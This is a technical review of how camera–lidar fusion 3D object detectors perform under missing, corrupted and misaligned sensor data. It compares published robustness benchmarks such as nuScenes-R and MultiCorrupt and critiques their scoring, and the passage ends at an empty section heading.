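# How camera–lidar fusion detectors cope with failed, missing and misaligned sensors

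## How camera–lidar detectors work and how their failures are scored

A camera–lidar fusion detector is a neural network that takes camera images and lidar scans of the same scene and outputs 3D boxes around cars, pedestrians, cyclists and other objects. Automated vehicles use these detectors because the software that predicts what other road users will do and plans a path around them needs positions in metres. Researchers mostly build and compare detectors on recordings in which every sensor works, sits where its calibration file puts it and delivers its data on time. On the road, however, lenses collect mud and brackets work loose. How well a detector still performs then depends on how the network combines its two inputs, and its measured performance also depends, more than one might expect, on the scoring method.

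### Two sensors and the link between them

A camera records colour and brightness. Its images are dense and make it easy to tell a cyclist from a signpost, but a pixel fixes only a direction, so a network has to estimate distance from appearance. A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to each reflecting surface, producing a cloud of 3D points. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind one of the main public driving datasets, reports that the lidar on its cars has an accuracy of ±2 cm and a range of up to 70 m. The points carry no colour, though, and they are sparse. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that under 5% of camera features coincide with a lidar point when the scanner has 32 beams.

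The two sensors therefore miss different things. Caesar and colleagues compared a lidar-only detector, PointPillars, with a camera-only one, MonoDIS, using average precision (explained below) on a scale from 0 to 100. On cars, the lidar detector scored 68.4 and the camera detector 47.8. On bicycles, the lidar detector scored 1.1 and the camera detector 24.5, because a bicycle is thin and returns few laser pulses. Both kinds of detector have improved a good deal since 2019, but the physics behind this pattern is the same.

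To use both sensors at once, software has to work out which pixel shows the same bit of the world as which lidar point. Each sensor measures in its own coordinate frame. The extrinsic calibration stores, for each sensor, the rotation and translation that carry its frame into the vehicle's; Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, the paper that introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, write it as a 4×4 matrix. The vehicle also moves between one measurement and the next, so the timestamps matter too. For a lidar point $x_L$ measured at time $t_L$ and an image taken at time $t_C$, the position of the point in the camera's frame is

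$$x_C = T_C^{-1}\,P(t_C)^{-1}\,P(t_L)\,T_L\,x_L$$

where $T_L$ and $T_C$ are the two extrinsic matrices and $P(t)$ is the vehicle's pose in the world at time $t$. Reading from the right, the point goes from the lidar to the vehicle, from the vehicle to the world, back to the vehicle as it stood when the camera fired, and then into the camera. The lens parameters turn $x_C$ into a pixel.

An error in either extrinsic matrix displaces every point. The displacement from a rotation error grows with distance, and an error of one degree shifts a point 50 m away by about 0.9 m. A wrong timestamp selects the wrong pose. Even with correct timestamps, the formula compensates only for the vehicle's own movement. If the image is 100 ms older than the lidar scan, a car crossing at 15 m/s has moved 1.5 m in between, and calibration cannot correct the resulting misalignment.

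The public datasets keep both errors small. On the nuScenes cars, each camera fires when the lidar sweeps across the centre of its view. For the Waymo data, Sun and colleagues report a synchronisation error between −6 and +8 ms in practically every frame, or about 12 cm for the same crossing car. A detector trained on such recordings has little chance to learn that its inputs can be misaligned.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu et al., 2022) sorts fusion methods by where they combine the two sensors' data. In early fusion, software projects each lidar point into the image and appends the image features at that location to the point. A lidar detector then processes the enriched point cloud. In deep fusion, separate networks extract features from each sensor's data, and the detector combines them in a common space. In late fusion, two complete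 detectors each produce a list of boxes, and a post-processing step merges the lists. Late fusion copes best with a dead sensor because the other detector keeps working. However, engineers must maintain three modules and usually cannot train the whole system jointly, because the merging step is not differentiable. Early fusion is the most vulnerable to lidar failure because, without points, there is nothing to append the image features to.

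### BEVFusion-MIT and TransFusion

Most recent detectors use deep fusion, and how vulnerable they are to sensor failures depends on the design. Two designs from 2022 appear often in robustness tests, and they respond quite differently to a lost sensor.

The first is the BEVFusion of Liu and colleagues, here called BEVFusion-MIT to distinguish it from the detector of the same name that Liang and colleagues released in the same year (BEVFusion-PKU). It converts the data from both sensors to a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a top-down map around the vehicle. For the lidar, a network extracts features from the point cloud and flattens them along the height axis. Camera images lack distance, so for every cell of the image feature map the network predicts a probability for each of 118 possible depths, from 1 to 60 m in half-metre steps. It then places a copy of the feature at each depth along the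 line of sight, scaled by the probability of that depth. Six cameras with feature maps of 32 by 88 cells give about two million such points per frame. The detector pools all the points that fall into the same grid square, typically 0.4 m wide, to produce a camera map with the same layout as the lidar map.

Next the detector stacks the two maps and passes them through a few convolutional layers. Liu and colleagues include these layers because errors in predicted depth often place an object's camera features slightly off its lidar features, and a convolution can combine features from neighbouring squares. A final stage outputs a heat map of object centres and each object's size, heading and speed.

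When the camera input is lost, half of the stacked map is blank. The convolutional layers were trained on complete maps, and the design has no mechanism for ignoring the blank half. Losing the lidar does more damage, because predicted depth is then the only evidence of distance, and the layers after the stack were trained with precise lidar geometry alongside it. To save time, Liu and colleagues compute in advance which grid square each camera point falls into, which is valid as long as the calibration does not change. If a camera tilts on its mount, its features are still assigned to the old squares.

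TransFusion, by Bai, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *TransFusion*, handles the sensors one after the other. A lidar network produces a BEV feature map and, from it, a heat map for each object class. The strongest local peaks become object queries, which are feature vectors that each stand for one candidate object at one position. A first transformer layer refines the queries using lidar features alone and outputs an initial set of boxes. A second layer brings in the images. It projects each box into the camera that covers it and computes a weighted sum of the image features there (cross-attention), with weights that training has tuned. To keep the attention near the object, Bai and colleagues multiply the weights by a mask

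$$M_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(i-c_x)^2+(j-c_y)^2}{\sigma r^2}\right)$$

in which $(c_x,c_y)$ is the projected centre of the box, $r$ the radius of a circle around its projected corners, and $\sigma$ a setting for the width. A query that lies outside every camera's view skips this layer and keeps its lidar box.

That skip is also why TransFusion should survive the loss of its cameras, since it has a usable set of boxes before it uses any image. Losing the lidar, however, removes the candidates. TransFusion does have a component that uses images to help choose the queries, but it attaches image features to the lidar BEV map, so it also depends on lidar. Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, attribute the detector's high sensitivity to damaged lidar data to this dependence.

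TransFusion depends less on calibration than BEVFusion-MIT does, because it uses calibration only to place the mask on the image. When Bai and colleagues added a 1 m error to the camera-to-lidar translation, TransFusion lost about 0.5 points, while two fusion methods that tie each lidar point to a fixed pixel lost 2.3 and 2.9. Beemelmanns and colleagues nevertheless list spatial misalignment among the faults that hurt TransFusion badly. These findings may not conflict, because Bai and colleagues changed only the matrix between the sensors, whereas Beemelmanns and colleagues classify misalignment as a disturbance of the lidar data, which would affect the queries directly.

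### Datasets and scores

Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from three public datasets.

| Dataset | Recorded in | Cameras and lidars | Labelled frames | A detection counts when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | Karlsruhe | 4 cameras, 1 lidar | about 15,000 | boxes overlap by 70% (cars) or 50% (pedestrians, cyclists) |
| nuScenes (2019) | Boston, Singapore | 6 cameras, 1 lidar | about 40,000 | centres lie within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m |
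| Waymo Open (2019) | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | about 230,000 | boxes overlap by 70% (vehicles) or 50% (pedestrians) |

Sensor layout limits what a failure test can show. KITTI's annotators labelled only objects in front of the car. The nuScenes cameras cover the full circle, so a detector that loses its lidar can still in principle find everything around it. According to Bai and colleagues, the Waymo cameras cover only about 250 degrees, so a detector without lidar has no data for the remaining 110. Labelling and scoring also favour lidar. On nuScenes, annotators boxed an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, and the Waymo evaluation ignores objects with no lidar points. A camera-only detector therefore gets no credit for detecting an object that only a camera could have seen.

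All three datasets score detectors by average precision. A detector gives each box a confidence score. Among the boxes above a given confidence cut-off, precision is the share that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision, and average precision is the area under the resulting precision–recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over object classes.

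KITTI and nuScenes define a match differently. According to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*, the official KITTI page, the 3D benchmark uses the overlap between the predicted and true 3D boxes, which is the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. The 70% and 50% thresholds are given in cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the page for the 2D benchmark, and Caesar and colleagues use them when applying KITTI's rule to other detectors. nuScenes uses only the distance between the two box centres on the ground, and its mAP averages over four distance limits and ten classes.

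If the predicted box for a 4.5 m car is perfect except that it sits 0.9 m too far forward, it shares 3.6 m of a combined 5.4 m with the true box. That is an overlap of 67%, which counts as a miss and a false alarm under KITTI's rules but as a match at three of the four distance limits under nuScenes. For a pedestrian with a footprint 0.6 m across, an error of 0.6 m reduces the overlap to zero. When Caesar and colleagues scored detectors by overlap, average precision on pedestrians and bicycles fell to zero and the detectors could not be ranked. They chose centre distance partly so that camera-only methods, which tend to misjudge distance, could be compared with lidar.

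The choice between centre distance and overlap affects the results of failure tests. A detector that has lost its lidar often still finds an object but places it a metre off, which lowers its score under centre distance and can reduce it to almost zero under strict overlap. Yu and colleagues had this problem on Waymo and lowered the overlap threshold to 30% for their camera-only comparison detector.

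nuScenes also has a headline score of its own, the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

$$\text{NDS}=\tfrac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_k)\big)\Big]$$

The five errors $e_k$ measure position (metres), size, heading (radians), velocity (metres per second) and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. They cover only boxes that match a real object within 2 m. PointPillars and MonoDIS, the two detectors compared earlier, have almost the same mAP (30.5 and 30.4) but different NDS values (45.3 and 38.4). MonoDIS has an average velocity error of 1.55 m/s, which the formula caps at 1, so it scores zero for velocity. Its average position error is 0.74 m, against 0.52 m for PointPillars.

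Waymo's detection challenge also ranks entries by a modified average precision, which weights each correct detection by the accuracy of its heading (*3d detection*, the challenge's official page).

### Faults, and two ways to judge a detector under them

The 2022 benchmark by Yu and colleagues was, by their account, the first to test existing fusion methods on a common set of sensor faults. They trace each fault to a cause they had encountered in practice. Their causes and those of later tests fall into five kinds.

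- A whole type of sensor data is missing. Physical damage to the lidar, for instance, leaves the detector with no points at all.
- Part of the data is missing. In rain, a black car may reflect so little laser light that the lidar returns almost no points from it, while a white car beside it looks normal. One dead camera out of six belongs here too.
- The data arrive but something has corrupted them. Mud on a lens hides part of every image, and fog shortens the lidar's range as well as blurring the pictures.
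- The sensors are spatially misaligned. Vibration or a loose mount turns a camera slightly, and the stored calibration no longer describes where it points. These errors can build up with mileage.
- The sensors are temporally misaligned. An unstable onboard computer or an overloaded cable holds back one stream, and the detector combines a fresh scan with an old image. In rare cases, Yu and colleagues write, a stream can stay stuck for over a minute.

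All of these failures are benign, meaning that nobody caused them deliberately. Adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the scene, a sensor or its data to make the detector fail, need separate tests.

The usual summary of a detector's behaviour under such faults is its relative robustness, the score under the fault divided by the score on clean data:

$$R=\frac{P_{\text{fault}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

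Yu and colleagues average the numerator over kinds and severities of fault before dividing, and Beemelmanns and colleagues call the same ratio "resistance ability". A value of 1 means that the fault did not lower the score. The ratio makes detectors with different clean scores comparable, which is convenient for ranking them. But it does not compare them with the obvious alternative for a vehicle, which is to switch off the fusion network and run a simpler detector on whichever sensor still works.

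Yu and colleagues argue that when one type of sensor fails, a fusion detector should do at least as well as a detector built for the other sensor alone, which is called the single-sensor baseline. Otherwise, they say, developers might as well run two separate networks and merge their boxes afterwards, an approach known as late fusion.

If $B$ is the baseline's score, the requirement is $P_{\text{fault}}\ge B$, or equivalently a relative robustness $R\ge B/P_{\text{clean}}$. The minimum $R$ therefore depends on which sensor has failed. Liu and colleagues report an mAP of 66.4 for BEVFusion-MIT with both sensors, 57.6 for a lidar-only version and 33.3 for a camera-only version. By these figures, BEVFusion-MIT would need an $R$ of at least 0.87 without cameras, but only 0.50 without lidar. An $R$ of 0.7 would be a poor result without cameras but an excellent one without lidar. Using NDS instead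 of mAP raises the minimum for a lost lidar from 0.50 to 0.58.

A fusion detector can have higher relative robustness than another and still do worse than a lidar-only detector when its cameras fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lidar-only detector scores 60. Fusion detector A scores 64 on clean data and 58 without cameras, a relative robustness of 0.91. Fusion detector B scores 74 on clean data and 62 without cameras, a relative robustness of 0.84. A has the higher ratio, but without cameras only B still outscores the lidar-only detector, so a user of A would do better to switch to the lidar-only detector when the cameras fail.

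Bai and colleagues blanked out some or all of the six nuScenes images by setting their features to zero, then measured the mAP of TransFusion and of two simpler fusion methods built on the same lidar detector. That detector scores 60.0 mAP by itself.

| Images lost | None | One | Three | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation of lidar and image features | 63.3 | 59.8 | 50.9 | 39.5 |
| Fusion as in PointAugmenting, an earlier method | 64.2 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 47.0 |
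| TransFusion | 65.6 | 65.1 | 63.9 | 61.7 |

The concatenation method with one image missing and TransFusion with no images have similar relative robustness, 0.945 and 0.941. But the concatenation method scores 59.8, just below the lidar-only score of 60.0, while TransFusion scores 1.7 points above it. The concatenation method's 0.2-point shortfall is too small to mean much by itself, but with no images the method scores a third lower than its own lidar detector would alone.

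It is a little odd that TransFusion beats its lidar-only version even without images. The margin may come from its extra transformer layer and six more epochs of training rather than from fusion. Whether a detector passes also depends on the choice of baseline. CenterPoint, another lidar-only detector in the same experiments, scores 57.4, and against that baseline the concatenation method would pass with one image missing and fail with three. Passing also doesn't prove that a detector is good at fusion. A detector that ignored its cameras would have a relative robustness of exactly 1 when they failed, so the clean score has to be reported alongside the other two numbers.

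Bai and colleagues add that a vehicle could disable the image stage once the cameras are known to have failed, and run TransFusion as a lidar detector. That would guarantee the baseline performance, provided the vehicle detects the failure. TransFusion has no camera-only mode to use if the lidar fails, and its robustness tests degraded the images and the calibration but never removed the lidar data.

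## The 2022 nuScenes-R and Waymo-R tests: detection without lidar

Yu and colleagues removed the lidar data in their benchmark, which they published as a preprint in May 2022 and revised for a computer-vision workshop in 2023. The revision changes some numbers and drops one claim. Researchers were still testing new detectors against the same faults in 2026.

### Seven simulated faults

The benchmark toolkit applies one fault at a time to a clean driving dataset. Yu and colleagues ran it on nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset to create nuScenes-R and Waymo-R. The labels stay the same because a sensor fault does not change where the surrounding cars are. The toolkit applies each fault to the whole dataset, although such faults are rare on the road, so the scores measure performance during a fault.

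| Fault | What the toolkit does |
|---|---|
| Limited lidar field of view | keeps only the points within 90° or 60° either side of straight ahead, or no points at all |
| Lidar object failure | deletes the points inside an object's box, with a probability of 50% |
| Stuck lidar | repeats the preceding scan in half of the frames |
| Stuck cameras | repeats the preceding images in half of the frames |
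| Missing cameras | removes one camera, or every camera except the front one |
| Dirty lenses | pastes mud spots over the images |
| Spatial misalignment | rotates each camera's stored calibration by 1° to 5° and shifts it by 0.5 to 1 cm |

The team sprayed real mud on transparent film, held the film over a lens, photographed a white background and cut out the mud spots. For the stuck frames, they tested nine levels, from 10% to 90% of frames, but kept only the 50% level because scores fell linearly as the share of stuck frames grew.

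Yu and colleagues explain in the 2023 version that the field-of-view settings represent two situations. Losing every point represents a hardware fault. The 60° and 90° settings represent a production car with a single working forward-facing lidar, running a detector trained on data from a car with 360° coverage.

The 2022 version tests the lidar-only detector CenterPoint, the camera-only detector DETR3D, and the fusion detectors TransFusion, PointAugmenting and MVX-Net. The last two attach image features to individual lidar points. The 2023 version adds BEVFusion-PKU, which is not quite a neutral choice because seven of its nine authors also worked on the benchmark.

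For each detector, the toolkit's summary figure is a mean over faults and severities:

$$mP_R=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}P_{f,s}$$

Here $P_{f,s}$ is the score under fault $f$ at severity $s$, $F$ is the number of faults, and $S$ is the number of severities. Dividing $mP_R$ by the clean score gives the relative robustness $R$.

### Scores with and without lidar

The table gives mAP on nuScenes. A dash means that the fault does not touch any sensor the detector uses.

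| | CenterPoint (lidar) | DETR3D (cameras) | PointAugmenting | MVX-Net | TransFusion | BEVFusion-PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 56.8 | 34.9 | 46.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 67.9 |
| No lidar points | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | not reported |
| Lidar within 60° either side | 15.6 | – | 13.3 | 17.6 | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| Lidar object failure | 28.4 | – | 21.3 | 34.0 | 34.6 | 39.2 |
| Stuck lidar | 26.1 | – | 25.3 | 35.2 | 33.4 | 34.4 |
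| Stuck cameras | – | 17.3 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| Missing cameras | – | 14.5 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 64.9 | 65.5 |
| Dirty lenses | – | 14.3 | 40.7 | 45.5 | 65.5 | 65.3 |
| Spatial misalignment | – | 24.2 | 43.6 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 67.4 |

With no lidar points, each of the three fusion detectors in that test scored 0 on both nuScenes and Waymo, even though their cameras still worked. DETR3D scored 34.9 on the same images, so all three fusion detectors fail the single-sensor test that Yu and colleagues propose.

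Partial lidar loss makes the same dependence easier to measure. When the lidar's field of view is limited to 60° either side, a third of the full circle, TransFusion keeps 30% of its clean mAP and CenterPoint, which uses no cameras, keeps 27%. With 90° either side, half of the circle, they keep 44% and 41%. This is roughly what one would expect from a detector that works normally where it has lidar points and finds nothing elsewhere, even though the six cameras cover the whole circle. In the object failure test, TransFusion keeps 52% of its score and CenterPoint 50%, although the objects whose lidar points were deleted are still visible in the images.

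Under all three of these partial lidar faults, TransFusion's mAP is lower than the 34.9 that DETR3D reaches with no lidar at all, though in two of them the gap is small (34.6 and 33.4). TransFusion's NDS is higher, at 45.8 to 53.6 under these faults compared with 43.4 for DETR3D on clean data. Precise boxes raise NDS, and TransFusion's boxes are precise wherever it still has lidar points. mAP is probably the better guide for a vehicle that needs to know whether anything is behind it.

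Camera faults hardly affect TransFusion, which averages 65.7 across the four faults (a relative robustness of 0.98) and scores 64.4 with only the front camera working. MVX-Net averages 44.3 (0.73) and falls to 17.5 with only the front camera working, less than a third of lidar-only CenterPoint's score.

### Why the loss is so lopsided

TransFusion's accuracy changes little without its cameras but collapses without lidar, because its object candidates come from a map of lidar features. Images help to choose and refine these candidates, but only by adding to what the lidar supplies, so without lidar there are no real candidates to work on.

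The cameras also contributed little to TransFusion's accuracy. Yu and colleagues put the gain from adding images at 1.5 points of NDS, out of 70.9. Because TransFusion gains so little from images, its relative robustness of 0.98 is weak evidence that it handles bad ones well. The mAP gain was probably larger, since Bai and colleagues saw a drop of 3.9 points when they blanked out all six images, but that is still small compared with the lidar's contribution.

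MVX-Net attaches image features to lidar points early, so its later layers were trained only on points that carried those features. Blank images change the input to all of those layers, which would explain why MVX-Net loses so much more accuracy than TransFusion. Without lidar, MVX-Net and PointAugmenting have no points to attach image features to, so their designs guarantee a score of 0, and TransFusion's design practically guarantees it too.

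BEVFusion-PKU builds a complete top-down map from the cameras alone, so it could in principle detect objects without lidar. Yu and colleagues include it in the 2023 averages but not in their test of total lidar loss, where that design ought to have shown an advantage.

### The average, the dirty lens and the retraining

In the 2022 version, TransFusion's $mP_R$ on nuScenes is 52.8, which gives an $R$ of 0.79. Two omissions raise these figures. The formula calls for an average over all severities, but for the field-of-view fault Yu and colleagues enter only the 60° score of 20.3 and leave out the 0 for total lidar loss. The nuScenes averages for the fusion detectors also leave out object failure, so the 52.8 is a mean of six faults instead of seven. The 2023 version includes object failure, which lowers $mP_R$ to 50.2 and $R$ to 0.75. It still uses the 60° score, but replacing that score with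 0 would lower $R$ only to 0.71.

So the omission of total loss matters less than the averaging. Four of the seven faults affect only the cameras, and a detector that makes little use of its cameras scores well on them almost automatically. CenterPoint has no cameras, so Yu and colleagues average its score over the three lidar faults alone and report an $R$ of 0.41. If CenterPoint were also scored on the four camera faults, which cannot affect it, its $R$ would be 0.75, the same as TransFusion's. Yu and colleagues write that all fusion methods are more robust than single-sensor ones to faults in either sensor. In the 2023 figures, this is only narrowly true for lidar faults, where the fusion detectors score between 0.43 and 0.47, compared with CenterPoint's 0.41.

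The 2022 text also claims that every method does worse with dirty lenses than with missing cameras, and suggests that networks cope better with a black image than with a soiled one. Whether dirty lenses are worse depends on which missing-camera test is used. MVX-Net scores 45.5 with dirty lenses, slightly less than with any single camera missing (45.8 to 55.2) but far more than with only the front camera (17.5). PointAugmenting shows the same order. TransFusion is an exception even when only one camera is missing, scoring 65.5 with dirty lenses and 65.3 without its front camera. The comparison also seems to be between mud on all the cameras and the loss of one, so it gives little evidence about whether soiled images are worse than black ones. The revised paper drops the claim.

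To make MVX-Net cope better with sensor faults, Yu and colleagues continued its training on a mixture of clean and faulty data. They considered it the most balanced of the three fusion detectors. They first trained it on one fault at a time. Training on scans with a limited field of view raised the score on that fault only from 17.6 to 18.4 and cut the clean score from 61.0 to 54.2. Training on lidar faults lowered the average score over all faults, whereas training on camera faults raised it, so they left lidar faults out of the final mixture. Its faulty data was split equally among stuck cameras, missing cameras and misalignment. It included no dirty lenses because the mud masks were available only for testing.

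On nuScenes, this retraining raised MVX-Net's overall $R$ from 0.63 to 0.69. About a third of that gain comes from a drop in the clean score, the denominator of $R$, from 61.0 to 59.4. The rest comes from better handling of camera faults, under which the mean score rose from 44.3 to 49.1. Under lidar faults, the mean score fell from 26.4 to 24.6 and relative robustness fell from 0.43 to 0.41. On Waymo, overall $R$ rose from 0.74 to 0.80, while relative robustness under lidar faults stayed at 0.47. The retraining is useful for a vehicle with unreliable cameras, but it does not fix the weakness to lidar faults that the benchmark had exposed, and it could not have helped with total lidar loss, given how MVX-Net works.

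### An independent check with thinner scans

Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection*, tested lidar dependence by removing part of the lidar data. The nuScenes lidar has 32 lasers stacked vertically, and each traces a ring, or layer, around the car. They kept only 16, 4 or 1 of these layers in one test and deleted points at random in another.

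| mAP on nuScenes | All 32 layers | 16 layers | 4 layers | 1 layer | Random half of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 59.0 | 42.4 | 27.1 | 2.2 | 53.8 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 54.0 | 47.5 | 42.1 | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| PointPillars (lidar only) | 39.7 | 28.6 | 15.6 | 0.6 | 36.4 |
| FCOS3D (cameras only) | 29.8 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 29.8 |

Their fusion detectors have much lower clean scores than those in the 2022 benchmark. Their version of BEVFusion-PKU uses a simpler lidar network, and their copy of TransFusion has an NDS lower than its mAP, which is unusual. The size of each drop is more informative than the absolute scores.

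With one layer left, TransFusion has lost 96% of its score, which agrees with the 0 that Yu and colleagues found. It is already worse than the camera-only FCOS3D at four layers, whereas BEVFusion-PKU drops below FCOS3D only at one layer. The two detectors looked almost equally sensitive to lidar faults in the 2023 nuScenes-R averages (0.44 and 0.46), but they differ in the layer test. The likely reason is that the camera map in BEVFusion-PKU can contribute without a lidar candidate. Even so, at one layer BEVFusion-PKU gets about half the score of a network that uses only the same kind of images.

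Removing whole lidar layers harms detection more than deleting a similar share of points at random. Deleting a random half of the points lowers TransFusion's performance by 9% and BEVFusion-PKU's by 5%, while removing 16 of the 32 layers, which also discards about half the points, lowers their performance by 28% and 12%, respectively. Random deletion leaves a few points on most objects, but a distant pedestrian reached by only one or two lasers can be left with no points when those lasers are removed. A test that only deletes points at random will therefore make a detector look much safer than it is.

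Kårefjärds and colleagues also changed the layers that combine the two maps in BEVFusion-PKU and added a little noise in training. This raised the one-layer score to 21.0, still well below FCOS3D's, and lowered the score on full scans by 2.3 points.

On KITTI, cutting the lidar from 64 layers to 4 lowered MVX-Net's score from 62.9 to 6.0. CLOCs, a late-fusion method that scores pairs of camera and lidar detections, fell from 69.0 to 8.0. Both did worse than the lidar-only PointPillars, which still scored 15.2. This counts against the idea that late fusion copes best with a failed sensor. CLOCs did badly because it takes only 2D boxes from its camera detector and depends on the lidar for the third dimension. Late fusion protects against lidar loss only if the camera detector can produce 3D boxes itself. Even that is hard to show on KITTI because of its strict overlap rule, under which the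 camera-only detector in the same test scores just 3.5.

### What detectors of 2025 and 2026 still get wrong

Standard fusion designs still score almost zero without lidar. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) retrained a set of fusion detectors published since 2022 in the same setup and tested them on faults from nuScenes-R. TransFusion, BEVFusion-MIT, BEVFusion-PKU and four later designs all scored between 0.0 and 0.1 without lidar, and between 20.1 and 23.8 when the lidar covered only 60° either side of straight ahead. SparseFusion had the highest score on clean data, 70.9, but its four-point lead over TransFusion disappeared without lidar.

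The two BEVFusion detectors scored zero without lidar, which confirms that having a camera map is not enough. Zhang and colleagues then trained BEVFusion-MIT with modality dropout, which removes one sensor's data at random during training. Its score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but its clean score fell from 66.9 to 56.1. Their own modification, Grace-BEV, starts from a pretrained camera-only detector, keeps an image path that does not use lidar, and adds a small network that decides how much weight that path gets. It scored 32.8 without lidar and 68.3 on clean data. When they trained the same network without any examples of lidar loss, it scored 5.2 without lidar. Both the separate path and training with lidar loss were necessary, and MVX-Net's retraining in 2022 had neither. The camera-only detector from which Grace-BEV started scores 32.6, so Grace-BEV without lidar is barely better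 than that detector alone.

Some newer detectors beat that baseline. CMT, designed to run on either sensor, scores 37.8 without lidar in the same tests, and MoME, a 2025 detector that sends each object candidate to a lidar, camera or combined branch, scores 40.6. Thai, Ly and colleagues reran MoME for *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) and got 42.4. In their tests, object failure, which had cut the 2022 detectors' mAP by about half, lowered MoME's only from 71.2 to 69.5. MoME usually still finds an object that has no lidar points but appears in the images.

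MoME still depends more on lidar than on cameras, though the imbalance is milder. In the tests by Thai and colleagues, it loses 8 points without cameras and 29 without lidar. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since cameras measure distance less accurately than lidar. MoME's result is harder to excuse when lidar covers only 60° either side of straight ahead. It scores 48.2, only about 6 points more than with no lidar, although it has normal lidar data for a third of its surroundings.

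Not every new detector is tested without lidar. *MambaFusion* (2025) describes three robustness conditions: a missing front camera, only the front camera available, and lidar and camera data with unsynchronised timestamps. None of them covers the loss of lidar data, the failure that mattered most in the 2022 tests.

A detector that copes with missing lidar can still fail on bad lidar data. When Thai and colleagues gave MoME scans with simulated crosstalk, the false points that appear when lidars interfere with one another, its mAP fell to 10.8. This figure comes from one reproduction at one severity. Other detectors in the comparison stay above 67 under crosstalk, but those are published scores averaged over five severities. If the figure holds up, discarding the lidar scan under such interference would roughly quadruple MoME's mAP.

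## MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench: graded corruption of one or both sensors

Most of the nuScenes-R faults delete, repeat or shift data. Crosstalk and fog instead corrupt part of a complete scan that arrives on time. MultiCorrupt, which Beemelmanns and colleagues released in 2024, consists largely of such partial damage. The tool applies ten corruptions to nuScenes, each at three severities, and saves the result as a new copy of the dataset, so researchers can test a detector without changing how it loads data.

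| Corruption | Sensors affected | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness added to images | cameras | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Darkness (noise setting) | cameras | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Missing camera frames | cameras | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Random loss of points | lidar | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Beams left, out of 32 | lidar | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Fog (visibility) | both | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
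| Snowfall | both | 5 mm/h | 35 mm/h | 70 mm/h |
| Motion blur (spread of jitter) | both | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Spatial misalignment | both | 1° in 20% of data | 2° in 40% | 3° in 60% |
| Temporal misalignment | both | 20% of frames frozen | 40% | 60% |

For fog and snow, physical models alter the lidar points, and the tool then degrades the images to match. The summary score, mean resistance ability (mRA), averages relative robustness in NDS:

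$$\text{mRA}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\frac{\text{NDS}_{c,s}}{\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $c$ runs over the corruptions and $s$ over the severities. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five fusion detectors with publicly available weights. The last row of the table below is a recalculation from their figures.

| | CMT | SparseFusion | BEVFusion-MIT | TransFusion | DeepInteraction |
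|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.937 | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.993 | 0.969 |
| Darkness | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.988 | 0.929 |
| Missing camera frames | 0.974 | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.842 |
| Random loss of points | 0.925 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.851 | 0.882 |
| Fewer beams | 0.786 | 0.689 | 0.676 | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Fog | 0.806 | 0.767 | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.583 |
| Snow | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.759 |
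| Motion blur | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.866 | 0.826 | 0.832 |
| Spatial misalignment | 0.809 | 0.714 | 0.705 | 0.685 | 0.731 |
| Temporal misalignment | 0.788 | 0.777 | 0.742 | 0.777 | 0.768 |
| **Mean of all ten** | 0.865 | 0.834 | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.795 |
| **Mean without the three camera-only rows** | 0.827 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.744 |

Losing beams hurts every detector more than losing random points, even though the random test removes more of the scan on average (80% versus about 71%). Kårefjärds and colleagues had seen the same pattern with lidar layers.

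Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the ranking to how each network combines its two inputs. In DeepInteraction, a 2022 detector, image and lidar features exchange information early and with equal weight, so noise in one stream reaches the other. That fits its score of 0.842 with camera frames missing, where the other four detectors stay above 0.95. TransFusion relies on lidar for object candidates, which fits its scores of 0.985 with camera frames missing and 0.633 with lidar beams removed. SparseFusion detects objects almost independently in a lidar branch and a camera branch, then combines the two late. CMT keeps the two sensors' features separate until its object queries use them, and it was trained with sensors randomly missing.

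These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and the five networks also differ in other ways. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists CMT with images of 1600 by 640 pixels and a VoVNet image network, and BEVFusion-MIT with images of 704 by 256 pixels and a Swin Transformer. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that, in camera-only detectors, VoVNet copes better than ResNet with simulated snow, and Swin is weak when the lighting changes. Some of CMT's lead under snow may therefore come from its image network rather than its fusion method.

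### Camera faults in the average

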